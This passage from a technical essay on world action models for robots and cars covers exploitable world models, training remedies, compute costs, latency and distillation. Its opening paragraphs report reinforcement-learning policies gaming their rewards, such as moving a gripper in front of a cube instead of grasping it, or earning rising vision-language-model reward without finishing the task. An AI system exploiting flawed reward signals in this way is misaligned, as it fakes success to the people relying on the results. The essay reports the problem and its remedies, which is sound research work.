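Reinforcement learning makes these errors more dangerous because a policy tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, whether or not they work. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a policy learned to move its gripper in front of a cube instead of grasping it, because the first version of the world model got that movement wrong. The automatic judge that gives the reward can also be wrong. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy whose reward from a vision-language model kept rising although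 the policy never completed the task.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the reward that policy π earns on average in reality, and Ĵ(π) the reward it earns in the world model. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

so that choosing by the world model means choosing the worse policy. The paper proves that in a large, continuous range of policies such a pair essentially always exists, unless the world model ranks every policy as reality does or doesn't distinguish between them at all. The proof doesn't show that the pair differs by much or that training will find it. But it does explain why a correct ranking of six finished policies is no guarantee for reinforcement learning, which searches through far more. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a length of prediction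 within which any such mistake stays below a chosen size.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested keeping predictions short, among other remedies. They started many of the generated attempts just before a decisive moment, such as a grasp, so that fewer errors could build up first. They also updated the world model during training. It learned first from 1,500 attempts by the original policy, then from 1,000 by the improved policy, whose new movements it might otherwise have predicted poorly.

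The researchers tested this on each group of ten LIBERO tasks, starting from a VLA trained on one demonstration per task. Average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method with the same 2,500 attempts but without these remedies reached 50.9% and did not improve on the longest tasks. It also used a different, smaller video generator, so the remedies may not account for the whole gap.

This saves demonstrations but not robot time, since 2,500 attempts come to 250 per task. The same VLA trained on the full set of demonstrations reached 88.1% without a world model. Adding the world model raised that to 96.0%, so the two sources of data work well together.

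Other remedies make the generator more accurate. *DreamTrue* used extra training to make generated videos follow the robot's actions more faithfully, including when the actions fail. This cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The predictions were compared with results from a conventional simulator, so they don't show how well the model predicts real contact.

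A remedy also needs to be tested outside the generated world where the policy was trained. Xiaomi used reinforcement learning in its generated world to cut a driving policy's collision rate from 1.2% to 0.4%, or from 12 collisions to 4 in 1,000 test scenes. The test scenes were new, but the same kind of world model generated them, so part of the improvement may be specific to Xiaomi's simulator.

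The best outside test comes from comma.ai, which makes the openpilot driver-assistance system. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained one policy in a generated world and another in a simpler simulator that shifts recorded images to a new viewpoint. The shifted images contain flaws that grow with distance from the recorded path, and a policy can use them as a clue to how to steer. To prevent this, the researchers added noise that limited the visual information reaching the steering network to roughly 700 bits. They also gave the world model later frames from the real drive, so that the example steering it produced led back to where the human driver had gone.

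A third policy, trained only to imitate recordings, had the lowest error on recorded drives. But in MetaDrive, a separate hand-built simulator, it passed only 5 of 24 lane-keeping tests and 8 of 20 lane-change tests. The policy trained in the world model passed all 24 lane-keeping tests and 19 lane-change tests, and the one trained on shifted images passed all 44. Goff and colleagues then released both simulator-trained policies to 500 openpilot users. Over 40,026 trips, drivers used the world-model policy for 52% of the distance, compared with 48% for the other. This result shows that a policy can learn to steer in a generated world and then work on real roads. However, the policies only steered, a human supervised them, and how much drivers use a policy doesn't measure its safety.

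## What the adapted models cost to train and run

comma.ai's driving policy no longer needs its world model once training ends. Most WAMs keep their video backbone, so somebody pays for it during training and again every time the robot needs its next movements. In *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, NVIDIA's Moritz Reuss describes the result as a trade, in which a WAM may need less robot data but often needs more computing power.

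### The compute behind DreamZero

NVIDIA updated all the weights in DreamZero's 14-billion-parameter transformer when training the model on robot actions, and again when post-training it on single tasks such as folding shirts.

A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is

C = 6NT

where N is the number of parameters that training updates and T is the number of tokens the network processes. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. DreamZero trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, each with about 8,361 tokens, so

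T = 100,000 × 128 × 8,361 ≈ 107 billion

C = 6 × 14 billion × 107 billion ≈ 9 × 10²¹

One ZFLOP is 10²¹ operations, so the run took about 9 ZFLOPs. Reuss assumes that an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, runs at about 30% of its peak speed and needs 936 hours per ZFLOP. That gives roughly 8,400 H100-hours, or five and a half days on 64 chips.

The table compares this with some of Reuss's other estimates. π0-FAST is a VLA that outputs movements as compressed codes, and VLA Foundry is an open recipe for training a small VLA from scratch.

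| Training | Parameters | Tokens | ZFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, robot actions | 14 billion | 107 billion | 9 |
| π0-FAST, robot actions, 240,000 steps | 3 billion | 43 billion | 0.77 |
| π0-FAST, robot actions, 100,000 steps | 3 billion | 18 billion | 0.32 |
| Video generator plus DreamZero | 14 billion | 607 billion | 51 |
| VLA Foundry, all stages | 1.2 to 1.7 billion | 907 billion | 6.9 |

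These are one author's lower bounds, since they leave out data loading, communication between chips and the frozen encoders' computation. The figure of 51 is also partly a guess, because Wan's developers haven't published how much compute they used to train it. Reuss assumed it was trained on 500 billion tokens, the amount reported for another video model.

On these figures, DreamZero's action training took 12 to 28 times as much compute as π0-FAST's. The compute for the full stacks differs by a factor of about seven. The WAM's backbone has at least eight times as many parameters, while the small VLA processed more tokens, so this gap comes from model size and doesn't show that video pretraining inherently takes more compute than pretraining on text and images.

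Larger VLAs can also take a lot of compute to train. MolmoAct2 reports 9,216 H100-hours for three stages of robot training, slightly more than the estimate for DreamZero. But this figure is actual chip time, so it includes overheads that the DreamZero estimate omits.

Starting from an open video generator avoids most of the 51 ZFLOPs. UniPi had to pretrain its own in 2023 because no such generator was available. Reuss estimates that this pretraining took about 167 ZFLOPs, nearly nineteen times as much as DreamZero's action training, and suggests that the compute required kept most robotics laboratories from trying the idea.

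### Equal steps, unequal compute

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* trains DreamZero and the VLAs with the same batch size and number of steps, and describes this as keeping the compute budget comparable. The models do get the same number of examples, but each step takes far more compute for a WAM like DreamZero, because a video sequence has around ten times as many tokens as a VLA's few images and line of text.

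A 3-billion-parameter VLA trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 128 sequences would process 9 billion tokens, assuming 700 tokens per sequence, Reuss's figure for π0-FAST. This would take about 0.16 ZFLOPs, 1/56 of DreamZero's total. A 14-billion-parameter VLA trained on the same number of tokens would take 1/12 of DreamZero's total.

So DreamZero used much more compute than the VLAs it outperformed. This doesn't undermine the claim about data, because all the models learned from the same recordings. But a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could have used the extra compute for a larger VLA, more training steps or several training runs, and a comparison at equal training steps doesn't show which choice would have worked best. Longer training might also have made the VLAs overfit.

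### Training only part of the network

A cheaper way to adapt a large network is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix with 5,120 rows and columns holds 26 million weights. A LoRA adapter for it, made of one 5,120-by-16 matrix and one 16-by-5,120 matrix, has only 164,000 weights to train. NVIDIA tried LoRA on DreamZero and reports in a footnote that the results were "suboptimal", without giving figures.

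*Light-WAM* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) freezes its backbone, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, and trains LoRA weights, a few small adapters and a new action network. Like Fast-WAM, its policy learns to predict video but generates none at run time. Training updates 0.44 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for Fast-WAM. It uses 43 gibibytes of memory per chip instead of 71 and processes 4.25 times as many examples per second.

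Freezing the backbone accounts for little of that speed. Training still passes error signals back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters, so by the 6NT estimate LoRA saves at most about a third of the operations. A version of Light-WAM with the small frozen backbone but an action network like Fast-WAM's trained at 0.88 times Fast-WAM's speed, partly because its older autoencoder produces more tokens per frame. Most of the gain came from encoding the training clips in advance and halving the height and width of the video the model learns to predict. A simpler action network also helped.

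Light-WAM may have taken longer to train than Fast-WAM, despite its faster steps. On RoboTwin, the benchmark for two-armed robots, Light-WAM trained for 460,000 steps and Fast-WAM for 30,000. At the measured speeds, Light-WAM's run took longer unless Fast-WAM used batches of more than about 460 examples.

Light-WAM succeeded 97.2% of the time on LIBERO, about the same as Fast-WAM. On RoboTwin, where one policy learns 50 tasks, it succeeded 76.4% of the time, against 91.8% for Fast-WAM. Light-WAM also has a much smaller backbone and a different kind of action network, so the gap may have little to do with freezing the backbone. Training the same backbone once with adapters and once in full would be a better test.

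### From 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds

The first version of DreamZero took about 5.7 seconds on one chip to produce an action chunk that lasted 1.6 seconds. A robot that waited for each chunk would have stood still more than three-quarters of the time.

NVIDIA first let the robot carry out one chunk of actions while the model computed the next. The model then has to finish before the robot completes the current chunk, and NVIDIA aimed for 200 milliseconds so that the robot could also react to changes. The table shows the cumulative effect of the other improvements on GB200 chips, which are newer than the H100. The times are calculated from the reported speed-ups over the original 5.7 seconds.

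| Improvement, added to those above it | Total speed-up | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Newer chip only | 1.1× | 5.2 s |
| Two chips share the work of each step | 1.8× | 3.2 s |
| Reuse of predictions between steps | 5.4× | 1.1 s |
| Compiled code | 10.9× | 0.52 s |
| Faster low-level routines | 14.8× | 0.39 s |
| Four-bit numbers for most calculations | 16.6× | 0.34 s |
| A single denoising step | 38× | 0.15 s |

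Two chips can share the work because the model makes each prediction twice, once with the instruction and once without, and uses the difference to follow the instruction more closely. The predicted velocity often barely changes from one denoising step to the next, so the model can reuse it. When two successive velocities point in nearly the same direction, the model skips the next few calculations, which cuts the average number of calculated steps from 16 to four.

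Cutting DreamZero from four denoising steps to one required more training. With a single step, the model has to produce its final actions while the video is still mostly noise, and its ordinary training never included that combination. NVIDIA therefore added a last training stage, DreamZero-Flash, which raises the average noise level of the video from 0.5 to 0.875 and leaves the noise in the actions unchanged.

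In a table-clearing test, ordinary DreamZero made 83% progress with four steps and 52% with one, while DreamZero-Flash made 74% with one. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* claims the 38-fold speed-up comes "without degrading performance", but DreamZero-Flash, the version that achieves it, scored nine points lower than four-step DreamZero. The standard errors are 6 and 10 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or twice as large.

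### Comparing WAMs with VLAs

Reuss, citing the Fast-WAM paper by Yuan and colleagues, gives a latency of 590 to 800 milliseconds per chunk for two common kinds of WAM that generate video at run time, and about 190 milliseconds for π0.5. But the paper reports 190 milliseconds as the latency of Fast-WAM itself, so Reuss may have attributed that figure to the wrong model.

Li and colleagues timed several WAMs on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They took the π0.5 timing from an earlier paper that used the same card model.

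| Policy | Output at run time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Video and actions | 3,214 ms |
| MOTUS | Video and actions | 2,149 ms |
| Fast-WAM | Actions | 405 ms |
| π0.5 | Actions | 76 ms |
| Light-WAM | Actions | 72 ms |

Measured speed depends heavily on hardware and settings. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds in its developers' test, 405 in this one and 321 in *Faster-WAM*. *Faster-WAM* also measured 560 milliseconds for a version that generates video and actions together, and 252 for its own design. Generating video makes a policy much slower in all of these tests, and the 4090 figures suggest that π0.5 is several times faster than a WAM of ordinary size.

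When a model skips the video, its action network becomes the bottleneck. On the 4090, ten denoising steps for the actions take 357 of Fast-WAM's 405 milliseconds, while its video backbone takes only 36. *WAM-Cache* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) found that using two steps instead of ten lowered success on RoboTwin by less than 1.5 points, while using a single step lowered it by more than 20.

They also tried to reduce the backbone's computation by recomputing only part of each new image. Recomputing only the patches that had changed most lowered success from 90% to 53%. An object about to be grasped may hardly move, yet its exact position matters. Also recomputing the patches the action network relied on most, and refreshing every patch regularly, brought success back to within 1.8 points of the original. This removed 42% of the backbone's calculations, but the backbone ran only 1.23 times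 faster.

iWAM may be a better compromise for unfamiliar places, where Fast-WAM's design did badly. Kapoor and colleagues report that its delay is about a sixth of that of full video generation.

### Smaller models for the robot itself

NVIDIA offers its Cosmos 3 policy for the Franka arm in two sizes. The 16-billion-parameter version runs on a workstation beside the robot and sends it actions over a network. The 4-billion-parameter version, Cosmos 3 Edge, can run on a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit on board. NVIDIA says Cosmos 3 Edge generates 32 actions per prediction and controls the robot at 15 Hz. At 15 actions a second, each prediction covers 2.1 seconds, so the model doesn't need to make a new prediction for each action.

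Another option is distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one that the robot never has to run. Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *W2A*, first adapted a Cosmos video generator to footage of the robot. They recorded the generator's internal results halfway through denoising and compressed each list of 2,048 numbers to 482. They then trained a small action network from scratch with the loss

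L = L_actions + λ L_distill

The second term penalises the small network when its own internal results don't match the generator's. After training, they discarded the generator.

W2A takes 55 milliseconds per prediction on an A100, an older data-centre chip, and uses about 6 gigabytes of memory. The WAM mimic-video took about 21 times as long on the same hardware. W2A succeeded in 95.9% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 84.4% for the same network without distillation. Training the network to match random numbers instead of the video model's results lowered success to 69.2%, so those results must contain useful information.

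LIBERO mostly tests familiar conditions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy without the video model may handle large changes or unfamiliar object behaviour less well. Distillation also does not reduce the training needed, since somebody still has to adapt and run the large model first. *Speculative Action Generation for World Action Models* (2026) raises similar concerns about methods that distil a WAM's many denoising steps into one.

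### What a delay costs an arm or a car

All these timings come from robot policies. The table shows how far an arm or a car would move during the same delays.

| Delay | Arm at 20 cm a second | Car at 108 km an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 72 ms (Light-WAM) | 1.4 cm | 2.2 m |
| 150 ms (DreamZero-Flash) | 3 cm | 4.5 m |
| 800 ms (slower common WAMs) | 16 cm | 24 m |
| 5.7 s (first DreamZero) | 1.1 m | 171 m |

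The real reaction time can be longer. If a cup starts to slip just after the camera takes a picture, the slip can't affect the model's output until the next prediction. If predictions run back to back and take 150 milliseconds each, the response may take 300 milliseconds, during which the arm moves 6 centimetres and the car 9 metres. A policy that finishes several actions before predicting again reacts even more slowly. W2A carries out eight actions at a time, which takes about half a second at 15 actions per second, however fast the network is.

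A robot arm folding towels can tolerate slow predictions, and it can slow down near a fragile object. A car can't always slow down in time, and it has to carry its own computer. DreamZero needs two GB200s to bring its prediction time down to 150 milliseconds, while some vision-language-action models (VLAs) make more than 20 predictions a second on consumer graphics cards.

### When the trade is worth making

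A WAM pays for itself if the demonstrations it saves cost more than the extra compute:

hours saved × price of a demonstration hour > extra chip-hours × price of a chip-hour

Reuss's estimates are in chip-hours and include no prices, but they are enough to work out the break-even ratio between the cost of an hour of demonstrations and an hour on an H100. DreamZero's action training took about 7,700 more H100-hours than the longer π0-FAST run. If DreamZero spared its developers another 500 hours of recording, an hour of demonstrations would have to cost more than fifteen times as much as an H100-hour for the extra training to save money. If it spared them only 50 hours, the ratio would have to exceed 150. The cost of a demonstration hour should include the robot, the operator and the time spent resetting the scene.

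Fine-tuning a finished WAM can take a lot of compute even with very little data. NVIDIA post-trained DreamZero for 50,000 steps per task, which would take about 4,200 H100-hours at the earlier batch size and sequence length. For the fruit-packing task, which had 12 hours of demonstrations, that would be about 350 H100-hours per hour of data. Learning from 12 minutes of human video took another 10,000 steps, or about 840 H100-hours on the same assumptions.

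Developers can spread the cost of the main training run over many tasks and robots, but running costs grow with every robot. Two GB200s serving one robot for 2,000 hours a year use 4,000 chip-hours. That is nearly half the H100-hours used in DreamZero's action training, and the GB200 is a faster chip. Using more computing to reduce the need for demonstrations therefore looks best for slow work with an unusual robot, where demonstrations are scarce and a workstation can sit nearby, or where a distilled policy is good enough. It looks worst for ordinary driving, where demonstrations are already plentiful and every car would need its own fast computer.
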